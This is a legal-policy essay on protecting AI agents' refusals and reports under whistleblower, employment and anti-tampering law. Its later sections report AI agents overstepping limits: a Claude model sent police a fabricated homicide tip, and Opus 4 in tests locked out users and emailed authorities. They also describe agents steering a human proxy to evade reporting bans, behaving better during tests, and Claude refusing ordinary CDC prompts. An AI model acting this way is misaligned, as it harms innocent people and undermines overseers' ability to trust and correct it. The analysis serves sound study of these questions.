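New York's highest court found a different basis for protection in *Wieder v. Skala* (1992). Wieder, a junior lawyer, had asked his firm to handle his purchase of an apartment. The colleague it assigned neglected the work and lied about it. According to Wieder, two senior partners admitted knowing that the man was "a pathological liar". New York's professional rules required lawyers to report such dishonesty, but the partners declined to do so, offered to cover Wieder's losses and threatened to fire him if he made the report himself. He kept insisting, and the firm reported the colleague in December 1987. It fired Wieder the following March, a few days after he filed papers in its most important case.

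The court would not create a tort. It had left that to the legislature nine years earlier, when Joseph Murphy, the assistant treasurer, sued. But it allowed a claim for breach of contract. Judge Hancock reasoned that when a law firm hires a lawyer, both understand without saying so that they will practise law ethically. A firm that insists that the lawyer break a central professional rule defeats the only legitimate purpose of the job. Murphy's case differed because he did accounting as part of managing a company, and he and his employer did not practise a common profession. Hancock added that the contract does not implicitly include every ethical rule.

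This reasoning protects refusals as well as reports. *Associate At-Will Exception Extended to DR 1-102* (Emanuel, 2006) describes how a New York trial judge applied it to a lawyer fired for refusing to help his firm conceal its misconduct in an injury claim.

The protection recognized in *Wieder* has not spread far beyond law firms. Joseph Sullivan was the chief compliance officer of a hedge fund, a post that federal regulations require. He said that he had confronted the fund's majority owner for selling shares ahead of clients, and that the fund fired him days later. In *Sullivan v. Harnisch* (2012), Judge Smith rejected his claim, reasoning that compliance was not the whole purpose of Sullivan's job, since he had four other titles and a 15 per cent stake in the business, and that he did not belong to a self-regulating profession as Wieder did. Chief Judge Lippman, dissenting, said that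 compliance officers would learn to keep quiet. He also pointed out that employers could escape *Wieder* by giving an employee extra titles. New York's current statute, which has a reasonable-belief test, might help someone like Sullivan.

An AI bookkeeping agent would be on Sullivan's side of this line, because a company buys it to keep the books, and refusing to falsify them is only part of doing that properly. Lawmakers could still borrow the idea of an implied term by treating every contract for an AI agent as including a promise that the customer will not use it to break the law. The developer, as the other party to the contract, would enforce that promise.

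### When speaking up is the job

Government employees in the United States can also invoke the constitutional right to free speech, but the claim can fail if they spoke as part of their job. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), a defence lawyer told Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, that the police had obtained a search warrant with an inaccurate affidavit. Ceballos visited the site and concluded that the affidavit contained serious misrepresentations. For instance, the affidavit said that tyre tracks led to the property, but he doubted that parts of the roadway could show tracks. He wrote a memo recommending that the office drop the case. His supervisors continued the prosecution and, he claimed, later transferred him to another courthouse and denied him a promotion.

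The US Supreme Court ruled against Ceballos by five votes to four. It held that public employees who make statements as part of their official duties do not speak as citizens, so the First Amendment does not protect them from discipline for those statements. Writing such memos was part of Ceballos's job. In an earlier case, the court had protected a teacher who wrote to a local newspaper about school funding, which was not part of the teacher's job. The majority noted that whistleblower statutes and lawyers' rules of conduct might still protect people in Ceballos's position.

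The majority in *Garcetti* reasoned that an employer who disciplines an employee for official speech is only controlling "what the employer itself has commissioned or created". That phrase fits an AI agent better than it fits a prosecutor, since someone built the agent to order, and its refusals are as much a part of the product as the spreadsheets it makes. If lawmakers wanted to protect those refusals, they would have to do so explicitly, because an argument from free speech would conflict with *Garcetti*.

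Federal law protects federal employees who disclose wrongdoing, even in the normal course of their duties. But those whose main job is to regularly investigate and disclose wrongdoing must meet a harder standard. Under 5 U.S.C. 2302(f)(2), they must prove that an official acted against them in reprisal for the disclosure, while other employees can begin by showing that the disclosure contributed to the decision against them.

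The stricter test is sensible because an auditor's disclosures are the auditor's work, and a supervisor cannot judge that work without reacting to them. A poor rating may be good management if the report was careless, or reprisal if it was accurate but embarrassing. The same difficulty would arise with an AI agent that screens invoices. Almost any change to the agent would be a response to something it had accepted or refused, so a rule against changes that follow a refusal would forbid ordinary repairs.

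### Europe's data protection officer

Unlike *Balla*, European Union law treats a professional duty as a reason to protect the person who has it. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), many companies and public bodies must appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law, monitors their compliance and cooperates with the regulator. Article 38(3) requires the organisation to ensure that the officer receives no instructions about these tasks, and forbids it to dismiss or penalise the officer for performing them.

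This goes further than agency law, which frees an agent only from having to follow unlawful instructions. A company is not allowed to tell its officer to approve a new customer database, even if the database is lawful.

The EU's Court of Justice explained the rule's purpose in *Leistritz* (2022). Leistritz, a German company, dismissed its data protection officer in 2018, saying it was outsourcing the work. Under German law, a company that has to appoint a data protection officer needs just cause to dismiss them, even for reasons unrelated to data protection. The lower courts did not think a reorganisation was enough. The Federal Labour Court then asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR allowed such strong protection.

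The Court of Justice held that it did. The court said Article 38(3) essentially seeks to preserve the officer's functional independence and so make the GDPR effective. The article bars only dismissals for reasons connected with the officer's tasks, and does not govern employment generally. Member states may add protection, but they may not make a company keep an officer who no longer has the necessary professional qualities or does not do the job properly.

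The article also covers outsiders who serve as officers under a contract for services. This makes it a more useful model for AI than most employment law. The protection comes with the function, and it would make sense even if the officer had no livelihood to lose.

### Does a built-in refusal need protection?

Under the reasoning in *Balla*, the public would already be safe because a law-following AI agent refuses unlawful orders by design, so the law would not need to restrict how the company responds to a refusal.

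In one way this argument is more convincing for an AI agent than it was for Balla. The dissent's objection that lawyers may give in to keep their wages does not apply to an agent, which has no wages to lose.

But the reasoning in *Balla* also works only if the employer cannot change the duty, a condition the court had no need to mention. Gambro could fire Balla, but it could not rewrite the Illinois rules or make him forget them. He called the FDA a day after losing his job, and any lawyer hired to replace him would have had the same duty. By contrast, a company that retrains its bookkeeping agent to backdate invoices removes the safeguard itself, and nobody is left to report the backdating.

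How far the argument holds therefore depends on who controls the design. If the company rents the agent from a developer that lets customers give instructions but not retrain the model, the refusal is fairly secure. The company might still switch to a rival's agent, so the comparison with replacement lawyers works only if every agent on the market has to refuse too. If the company runs its own copy of a model and can train it further, it can remove the refusal. So can a developer that uses its own agents, or a government with enough leverage to order a special version. *Balla* is therefore least reliable for governments, the principals that O'Keefe and colleagues worry about most.

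In those cases the public needs some limit on the company's power to alter the agent, and functional independence is a better guide to how far that limit should extend than job security. The company should be able to correct an agent that rejects honest invoices, just as it can replace an incompetent data protection officer, but it should not be able to retrain the agent for rejecting a false invoice. The law could also bar the company from instructing the agent on what is lawful. A ban on all instructions would be unworkable because a bookkeeping agent needs them all day. California's distinction would help here too, by protecting refusals that the law clearly requires but not those that merely reflect a developer's caution.

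The Illinois court's worry about candour still applies in a different form. A company that cannot alter its agent may tell it less. The finance director could enter the false date in the job record before the agent sees it, and the agent would then draw up the backdated invoice without refusing.

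## Do whistleblower protections fit an AI that refuses or reports?

Whistleblower laws protect people, and many protect only those who report wrongdoing, not those who refuse to take part in it. An AI agent that refuses to backdate an invoice hasn't reported anything, and its duty to refuse neither requires it to report nor gives it permission to.

### Why a duty to refuse is not a duty to report

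An agent ordered to backdate an invoice fulfils its duty to refuse by leaving the date alone. It can then tell the tax authority, tell the company's auditors or tell nobody. A duty to report the order to the tax authority would concern a different act, so it does not follow from the duty to refuse.

The duty to refuse does not imply a privilege to report either. An agent with that privilege would owe the company no duty of silence (not-D(a, p, not-Y)), but human agents usually do owe one. Section 8.05 of the American Law Institute's text on agency forbids an agent to pass on the principal's confidential information for a third party's purposes. A clerk can honour both this duty and the duty to refuse by declining to falsify the record and keeping quiet about it.

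The rule that unlawful orders do not bind an agent does not help an AI that reports a crime after being told to keep quiet, because that order is usually lawful. American law seldom punishes people merely for failing to report a crime. Even the federal offence of misprision of felony requires an active step to conceal the crime.

Human agents have some freedom to report, but it comes from separate rules. The Institute's comments on section 8.05 let an agent tell law enforcement that the principal is committing a crime or is about to. Other rules impose a duty to report. Banks must report suspicious transactions, and Illinois required Roger Balla to reveal the sale of the defective dialyzers. Lawmakers who wanted AI agents to report would need to add a similar rule and decide whether it permits or requires reporting.

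### Which laws cover refusals?

The Texas rule from the deckhand's case protects only refusals. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law protects both refusals and reports. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, also protects both, but its test for refusals is stricter. An employee who reports needs only reasonable cause to believe that someone broke the law, while an employee who refuses is protected only if taking part would actually have broken the law.

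Section 806 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 (SOX) lists providing information, assisting investigations and taking part in proceedings as protected activities, but it does not list refusal. In *Civil Action to Protect Against Retaliation in Fraud Cases*, the whistleblower law firm KKC nevertheless counts refusal as protected. The difference may be small in practice, because the Act covers information given to a supervisor. A clerk who tells a supervisor "I won't enter this, because it would mislead the shareholders" has both refused and reported, and so has a stronger claim than one who silently leaves the entry undone.

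The European Union's Directive 2019/1937 and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, also protect disclosures but do not mention refusals.

### Three laws for people who report

| | Sarbanes-Oxley, section 806 | EU Directive 2019/1937 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection? | Employees of listed companies and of their contractors | People who learn of a breach through their work, including contractors, volunteers and former staff | Employees of frontier AI developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
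| What must they believe? | Reasonably, that the conduct is one of several federal frauds or violates securities rules | On reasonable grounds, that the information is true and concerns a breach the Directive covers | With reasonable cause, that the developer poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk, or has violated the law's rules for frontier developers |
| Whom may they tell? | A federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or a company investigator | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited circumstances | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate |
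| What counts as retaliation? | Dismissal, demotion, suspension, threats, harassment or other discrimination at work | Any unjustified work-related detriment prompted by the report | Any retaliation for the disclosure; the law also bans contracts and policies that prevent disclosure |
| Who must prove what? | The employee shows that the report contributed to the decision; the employer must then show that it would have acted anyway | The worker shows a report and a detriment; the employer must then justify what it did | Much the same as Sarbanes-Oxley |
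| What can they get? | Reinstatement, back pay with interest and other losses, including legal fees | Full compensation and interim relief, under national law | Court orders against the retaliation, and legal fees |

The rules of proof can decide a case, as in Trevor Murray's. He was a research strategist at the bank UBS, and securities regulations required him to certify that his reports expressed his own views. He told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to slant the reports. UBS fired him in 2012. A jury awarded him $903,300, made up of $653,300 in back pay and $250,000 for non-economic harm, according to *We Can't Have No Retaliation Part One* by the law firm Miller Nash.

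The federal appeals court in New York vacated the verdict because the jury was not required to find that UBS intended to retaliate. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. A whistleblower must prove that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's decision, but not that the employer acted with "retaliatory intent", which the Court took to mean something like animus. An employer can violate the Act even if it moves a whistleblower to another job because it sincerely believes they will be happier there.

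Murray lost his award anyway, because the appeals court vacated the verdict again in February 2025. The trial judge had told jurors that a report was a contributing factor if it "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him, but the appeals court held that the report "must actually cause or help cause" the dismissal (Claims Journal, 2025). The Supreme Court declined to revive the verdict that November.

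The Directive is more favorable to the worker on this point, because once the worker shows that they made a report and suffered a detriment, it presumes that the detriment was a reprisal. Since August 2, 2026, Article 87 of the EU's AI Act has applied the Directive to people who report breaches of that Act. Before then, the Directive protected them only if the breach also fell within another area it covers, such as product safety. An engineer who tells the authorities that a model provider concealed a serious incident can now rely on the Directive directly, although the details depend on each member state's law. The European Commission's AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

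SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, is narrower. It covers employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents, and it defines "catastrophic risk" roughly as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. An accountant at an AI company who finds a backdated invoice has to rely on other laws, such as section 1102.5.

### People who pass on what an AI found

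None of these laws requires the employee to have discovered the wrongdoing personally. Suppose the bookkeeping agent refuses to backdate the invoice and records its reason, and a clerk forwards the record to the audit committee of a listed company. If the clerk reasonably believes the order was part of a fraud on shareholders, Sarbanes-Oxley forbids the company from firing the clerk for forwarding the record. The Act also protects an employee who acts to "cause information to be provided", so it probably covers a clerk who tells the agent to send the file to a regulator.

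The clerk still needs a reasonable belief of their own. An AI's warning is some evidence, but how much depends on how often such warnings are right. A clerk who compares the invoice with the job record before forwarding the warning is in a much safer position than one who forwards every alert unread.

This indirect protection is worth having because a company that can treat its agent however it likes still cannot lawfully punish an employee for reporting what the agent refused to do. But the protection depends on an employee seeing the record, and companies buy bookkeeping agents partly to employ fewer of the bookkeepers who might see it.

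### Would a reasonable-belief test make sense for an AI?

Sarbanes-Oxley and SB 53 protect employees, and the Directive defines a reporting person as a natural person, so none of them covers an AI agent. If lawmakers extended the definitions to include AI agents, the next question would be whether an AI agent could meet the belief requirement.

American courts generally read "reasonably believes" to require that the employee actually held the belief and that a person with the same training and experience could have held it on the same evidence. The second requirement carries over to an AI agent fairly well, since a court can ask whether a competent bookkeeper would have thought the date false. The first is harder to apply because the agent's written reasoning is an imperfect record of what produced its action.

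There is also less reason to apply the belief test to an AI. The law forgives honest mistakes largely because people who fear the consequences of making one will stay silent. An AI agent has no job to lose, so it doesn't need that reassurance. The public needs its reports to be accurate, and developers can measure accuracy before release by giving the agent thousands of honest and dishonest ledgers and counting its errors. Requiring a low error rate before allowing AI reports seems better than inquiring, after each report, into what the agent believed.

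### What would retaliation against an AI be?

Of the ways a company might retaliate against an AI, replacing it looks most like dismissal. The Directive counts ending a contract for services early as retaliation, which protects self-employed people. But when a company cancels its subscription to a bookkeeping agent, the agent loses no income, and the same model keeps working for the developer's other customers.

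Deletion can mean several things. Ending a session is routine and happens whether or not the agent refused anything. Usually only the developer can destroy the model's weights, the numbers that hold what it learned in training. Wiping the agent's logs and memory matters more to the public, because these may be the only evidence of the order. A separate part of Sarbanes-Oxley already makes it a crime to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation, whether or not anyone suffered retaliation.

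Retraining has no close human counterpart, and it is a poor way to punish an agent for refusing. The copy that refused may have stopped running before the retrained version starts work, and the retrained version has never refused anything. Section 806 forbids discrimination against an employee because of what *that employee* did. To apply the same rule to AI, lawmakers would have to say whether "the AI" is the running copy, the underlying model or the product the company bought.

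Under *Murray*, a whistleblower need not prove retaliatory intent. That would help here, because a company that retrains its agent probably feels no animus towards it, and a test of intent would protect almost nothing. But the law would also treat ordinary repairs as retaliation, the same difficulty that arises with auditors. A developer that corrects an agent for wrongly reporting an honest invoice could not show that it would have retrained the agent anyway, because the mistaken report was its only reason for doing so. For an AI, the useful question is therefore whether the refusal or report was correct, which a test of causation does little to answer.

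### Is there a loss to compensate?

Relief under Sarbanes-Oxley is meant to make the employee "whole". Most of Murray's award was back pay, which an AI agent cannot lose. The other $250,000 was for non-economic harm, and a similar award to an AI would assume that the AI can suffer such harm. Developers have begun to look into this, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes an assessment of the model's "own potential welfare". That assessment falls well short of a finding of injury, however, and whether an AI's interests could ground rights is a separate question.

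Reinstatement is a more suitable remedy for an AI agent than money. A court could order the company to restore the version of the agent that refused, if someone had kept a copy. The order would make sense even if the agent had lost nothing, because the public would regain a safeguard.

### The Philadelphia tip

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which had a police tip form. The model's instructions barred it from logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street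 named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

*After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Associated Press, in Fortune, 2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic found the submission on September 28 and told the police in early October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) classifies the case separately, as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged that the incidents it found had minimal real-world impact, and it turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations.

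Anthropic thinks the model was only producing example content. The model had found no wrongdoing and was not defying anyone, so this was not whistleblowing, and we can learn little from it about how well an AI would judge real evidence of a crime. But the incident shows that an agent can, without intending to deceive, send the authorities a plausible first-person account of something that never happened, and that its developer may take more than two months to notice. A person who did the same would fail every reasonable-belief test and could face prosecution.

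### Should AI agents be free to report?

The best argument for letting agents report is that refusing often fails to prevent the illegal act. Balla's objection did not stop Gambro's planned sale of the dialyzers, but his call to the authorities did. A finance director whose agent refuses to backdate an invoice can simply backdate it without the agent. As agents take over work from clerks, they may also be the only witnesses to wrongdoing.

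The main problem is the number of false reports. Suppose bookkeeping agents handle a million tasks, of which 100 involve fraud. The agents detect 99 of the frauds and wrongly suspect fraud in only 0.5 per cent of the honest tasks. If they report every suspicion, the authorities receive about 5,100 reports, and 98 per cent of them accuse innocent people. A clerk with the same error rate would do far less damage, because clerks see far fewer ledgers and usually ask a colleague about an odd entry before reporting it.

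An agent may also be unable to tell whether its evidence is real. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 describes tests that placed the model in scenarios where its users were committing serious wrongdoing, gave it access to a command line and encouraged it to take initiative. The model often took bold action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing journalists and law enforcement. The wrongdoing was fictional, so those emails would have been false reports if actually sent. A business rival might exploit the same weakness by planting documents where an agent would read them.

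People give AI agents confidential material such as medical records, legal drafts and half-formed plans. They will share less if any of it might go to the police on a model's judgment, just as the Illinois court worried that clients would share less with their lawyers. An agent that reports lawbreaking in every country would also report dissidents where dissent is a crime.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules against their models independently reporting wrongdoing. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accepts that reporting severe misconduct to outsiders without permission could be justified in principle, once the model has exhausted other options. But it tells Claude to rule this out for now, because the model's judgment is not yet good enough, mistakes could do serious harm and society has no arrangements for handling such reports. The late 2025 version of OpenAI's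 Model Spec told models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, and gave whistleblowing as an example. Both companies let their models decline to help. These rules create no legal duty of silence, but under them a developer would treat an unauthorised report as a fault to correct through training.

A ban on outside reports can also lead a model to try to get a person to report for it. In case studies of how agents fail, Anthropic lists "coaching a human proxy" alongside altering records and hiding a code change. An agent can tell a clerk plainly why it refused without evading the ban, but it does evade the ban if it steers the clerk towards the regulator while hiding its purpose.

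For now, it is sensible to let the agent report inside the company, to a person the company has chosen in advance. The agent then does not breach confidentiality, a human checks the evidence before anyone makes an accusation, and existing whistleblower laws protect the human who takes the matter further. False alarms take some staff time but do little other harm.

Reporting fails if the report goes to the person who gave the order. A warning about a finance director should go to the audit committee or an outside auditor, because the director could delete it. When the unlawful order comes from the head of a government, there may be no safe recipient within the executive branch. The case for an outside channel, such as a court or a legislative committee, is strongest then, but a false report that the president is planning a coup could do far more harm than a false tip on a police website.

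## How can the law protect an AI's refusal by binding only people and companies?

Lawmakers can protect an AI agent's refusal without giving the agent any rights. They can forbid people to disable an agent's ability to refuse unlawful instructions, forbid them to use agents without that ability, or deny legal effect to what such agents do. A court can apply these rules without deciding whether an AI has interests, because they govern only people and companies.

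### Duties at four stages

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that the law could place duties on people who develop, possess, deploy or use AI agents, and give a sample rule for each.

| Who has the duty? | Sample rule | What it would mean for the backdated invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Take reasonable care to ensure that the agent is law-following. | The firm that trained the bookkeeping agent is liable if it carelessly built one that backdates invoices on request. |
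| Anyone who possesses the agent | Do not knowingly possess an agent that is not law-following, apart from listed exceptions. | The company may not keep a copy that it has retrained to backdate invoices. |
| The deployer, who makes the agent available to others | Pay for any failure to be law-following, regardless of fault. | A firm that rents out an agent of this kind is liable however careful it was. |
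| The user | Do not knowingly use an agent that is not law-following. | The company is liable if it switches to an agent that it knows will backdate invoices. |

The rules on possession and use protect a refusal most, because they also cover any agent that replaces the one that refused. The company may discard the first agent, but it gains little if it cannot lawfully use a more obedient one.

Lawmakers could enforce these duties after a breach. For example, they could treat the use of an agent that is not law-following as negligence in itself, so that a victim would not have to prove carelessness. They could also impose a civil penalty even if nobody was harmed. A penalty best suits the invoice example, because an inspector may find the retrained agent before it has falsified anything.

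O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that penalties after the fact are enough when the stakes are high. An agent's lawbreaking may be hard to detect, its effects may be hard to prove, and a company may be unable to pay. Where immunity rules block lawsuits against the federal government, Congress could let people sue it for harm done by its lawless agents.

### Approval before a government uses an agent

O'Keefe and colleagues propose letting an agency deploy an AI agent only if the agent reaches a minimum score on a test of how well it follows the law. They support this most strongly for government work in which lawless agents would threaten life, liberty or the rule of law. They are unsure about applying it to private companies, because a badly designed approval system could hold back innovation and intrude on personal freedom. A milder rule would require developers to disclose which laws their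 agents follow and how reliably.

They think the most significant objection is that testing could slow the government's adoption of AI. They are optimistic that this can be solved but leave the details to later work.

Approval also protects a refusal only while the agent stays the same. The test score would mean very little if an agency could retrain its agent the next day, so approval should apply to one version and lapse when anyone alters it. Hardware could help enforce this. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest chips that run only certified agents, and a law requiring the government to use such chips.

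### Denying legal effect

The law can also discourage people from using lawless agents, without having to punish anyone, by cancelling what those agents do. O'Keefe and colleagues call this nullification. If a lawless agent talked someone into a bad contract, that person would have what Hohfeld calls a power to cancel it. Courts could also set aside government directives that such agents issued.

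Suppose a benefits agency's AI refuses to cancel payments without the hearing that a statute requires, and the agency replaces it with an AI that will cancel them anyway. Courts can already set aside cancellations that break the statute. Under a nullification rule, they could set aside all of the new AI's cancellations without examining each one. This would remove much of the agency's reason for switching, but it would also undo lawful cancellations.

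Nullification adds little in the invoice case, because the tax authority can already disregard a false date. It also cannot undo physical harm, such as the crash of a candidate's campaign bus.

### How the law protects a catalytic converter

An anti-tampering rule protects the original machine by forbidding people to remove or disable a safeguard built into it. For decades, the US Clean Air Act has forbidden anyone to remove or disable an emission control that a manufacturer installed in a car to comply with federal rules (42 U.S.C. 7522(a)(3)). The ban covers any removal before the car reaches its buyer, but only knowing removal afterward. The Act also forbids people to make, sell or install parts mainly designed to defeat these controls if they know or should know the parts' intended use.

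Congress extended the ban in stages. In 1970 it forbade manufacturers and dealers to remove the controls after a sale. It added repair businesses and fleet operators in 1977, and ordinary owners only in 1990. A similar federal rule for safety equipment, the U.S. Code's *Making safety devices and elements inoperative*, still applies only to businesses, so it does not cover owners who disconnect their own airbags.

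The federal government can ask a court to stop violations of the emissions rule and to impose civil penalties. Section 7524 of the same title sets the maximum penalty, before adjustment for inflation, at $25,000 per vehicle for a manufacturer or dealer and $2,500 for anyone else.

The Act gives the catalytic converter no rights; the Act exists to keep the air clean, and the government enforces it for the public. The law protects the converter's function only while someone is driving the car, and the owner may scrap the car with the converter inside. A rule for AI agents could work the same way, by forbidding a company to run its bookkeeping agent without the safeguard but letting the company switch the agent off.

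The Clean Air Act also illustrates two weaknesses. First, enforcement depends heavily on the executive branch. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that in January 2026 the Justice Department told prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over the sale of devices that defeat diesel emission controls. The government may still seek civil penalties, E&E News' *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'* reports. A president who wanted more obedient AI agents could similarly stop enforcing a rule against tampering with them. Lawmakers would need to let someone outside the executive branch, such as a state or an affected citizen, bring a case.

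The other weakness is that the Environmental Protection Agency may exempt new vehicles "for reasons of national security". If lawmakers copied this exemption into a rule for AI, they would remove the protection from military AI agents, which O'Keefe and colleagues think need it most.

### Drafting a rule for the invoice

An anti-tampering rule for bookkeeping agents might read:

*No person may knowingly make an AI agent less likely to refuse to falsify financial records, unless the change is meant to correct mistaken refusals and the agent passes an approved test of such refusals before it returns to work.*

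If the finance director has the agent retrained because it refused to backdate the invoice, the company breaks this rule. The refusal was correct, so there was no mistake to fix. A court would not have to decide whether the company acted out of hostility towards the agent or whether the agent lost anything.

The harder cases involve agents that refuse too much. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Anthropic's model Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). An anti-tampering rule should not prevent such repairs.

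Suppose the bookkeeping agent wrongly treats invoices dated on a Sunday as forgeries. The company retrains it, and an inspector gives it 1,000 honest and 1,000 falsified invoices. These are three possible results:

| | Honest invoices refused | Falsified invoices refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 80 | 990 |
| After a careful repair | 5 | 988 |
| After a repair that removes the safeguard | 5 | 400 |

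A rule against any decline in the score would forbid the careful repair over a difference of two invoices, which could easily be chance. A minimum score of 980 would allow that repair but not the bad one, whatever the company said about its motives. The test should leave out cases where the law on dates is unclear.

The EPA has faced the same problem with car repairs since 1974. Arnold & Porter's *Freedom to Fix* (2026) explains that the agency does not treat a repair as tampering if the person making it has a "reasonable basis" for knowing that it will not worsen emissions. Passing an emissions test or restoring the vehicle to its certified design can provide that basis. Guidance from July 2026 confirms that a vehicle may depart from that design during a repair if the owner restores the design before the vehicle returns to service. Similarly, a developer could switch off refusals in a test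 copy of an agent to find a fault, as long as nobody put that copy to work.

Tests can fail even for car emissions, which are easier to measure than an agent's willingness to commit fraud. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official tests and reduced emissions during them. An AI agent might also recognise a test and behave better during it. Inspectors should therefore keep some of the test invoices secret and check a sample of the agent's real work.

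The word "knowingly" leaves another gap, because a company might retrain its agent to work faster and weaken its refusals without noticing. Lawmakers could close it by requiring the same test after any retraining.

The draft rule does not stop the company from replacing the agent, so it needs a duty on users alongside it.

### Protection from the user and from the developer

When a developer does not let customers retrain its agent, the law can penalise anyone who gets around that limit. This protects the agent's refusal from customers but not from the developer, which can retrain the agent for every customer at once.

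An anti-tampering rule may not bind the developer either, if it covers only changes to a finished product. Anthropic cannot alter a model already deployed on the US military's systems, as the California court found, and has to train a new one to replace it. Such a developer could leave a refusal out of the next version without tampering with the old one. The Clean Air Act avoids this problem for cars by also forbidding manufacturers to sell new vehicles without a certificate that the vehicles meet the Act's standards. The equivalent for AI would be to test each new version before release.

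A government or company that trains its own agents should need an outside inspector's approval before it changes what those agents refuse to do, because no supplier can restrain it.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' published rules generally let a model refuse an order but not resist correction afterwards. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution lets Claude act as a "conscientious objector", even towards Anthropic. Claude may object openly or decline to help, but it should not use deception or sabotage, or resist shutdown or retraining. If Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct, Claude should withdraw its help and become passive, but it still should not resist retraining.

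OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 and explained the changes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI says its models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest signal of that, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned a revision to guide development from 2027.

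An agent that followed Anthropic's rules would refuse to backdate the invoice, but it would then let its developer train the refusal away. There is good reason for this design, because an agent that resisted retraining whenever it thought the law supported it would be very hard to correct when it was wrong. Since the agent won't resist retraining, only rules that bind people can protect its refusal.

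### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the US government punished Anthropic for refusing to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had used Claude since 2024. The limits existed only in Anthropic's contract terms, and the company could not enforce them technically or see how the department used the model.

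In January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said he would otherwise designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation. In early March the department formalised it under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

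The California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism. The government argued that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused the contract term without criticizing the government publicly, but did not prove this to the court. The designation also fell outside the first statute, which covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. But the court said the department was free to choose another supplier.

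On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion. The second statute covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to deny its function, and the majority held that no bad motive is necessary. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each new version of Claude through training. It also rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term rather than for its views on AI regulation. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought the statute covered only subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits on how its product is used.

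On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear it.

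A law protecting refusals of unlawful orders would not have settled the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. The Pentagon asked to use Claude only for lawful purposes, and Anthropic's limits applied whether or not a use was legal. Anthropic thought existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The refusal also came from Anthropic rather than from Claude.

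The two rulings still matter for law-following AI. The California ruling protected Anthropic's public statements, and neither court held that a supplier may refuse a term and keep its contract. A developer that quietly declined to remove a safeguard would therefore have a weaker case than one the government punished for speaking out.

The appeals court's reading of "manipulate" could also hurt developers who train models to refuse unlawful orders. Such a model also withholds some functions from the department, and on the majority's reading the developer's good intentions would not matter. The department might reply that it never wants unlawful functions, but officials and developers will sometimes disagree about which functions are unlawful. If Congress requires law-following agents, it should also provide that building in a required refusal is not a supply chain risk.

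The government also had a more reasonable worry. According to Lawfare, it feared that Anthropic might build undisclosed guardrails into its products to serve the company's private view of morality. A commander needs to know in advance what a system will refuse to do. The disclosure rule that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest would help, as would testing each version before use, which the department already does.

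### Procurement terms and the 2027 defence bill

An "any lawful use" clause covers only lawful uses, so in principle it is compatible with an agent that refuses only unlawful orders. But it doesn't settle who decides whether a use is lawful, or whether the agent may refuse while that is in dispute. A better clause would state that the supplier does not breach the contract when its agent refuses a clearly illegal order.

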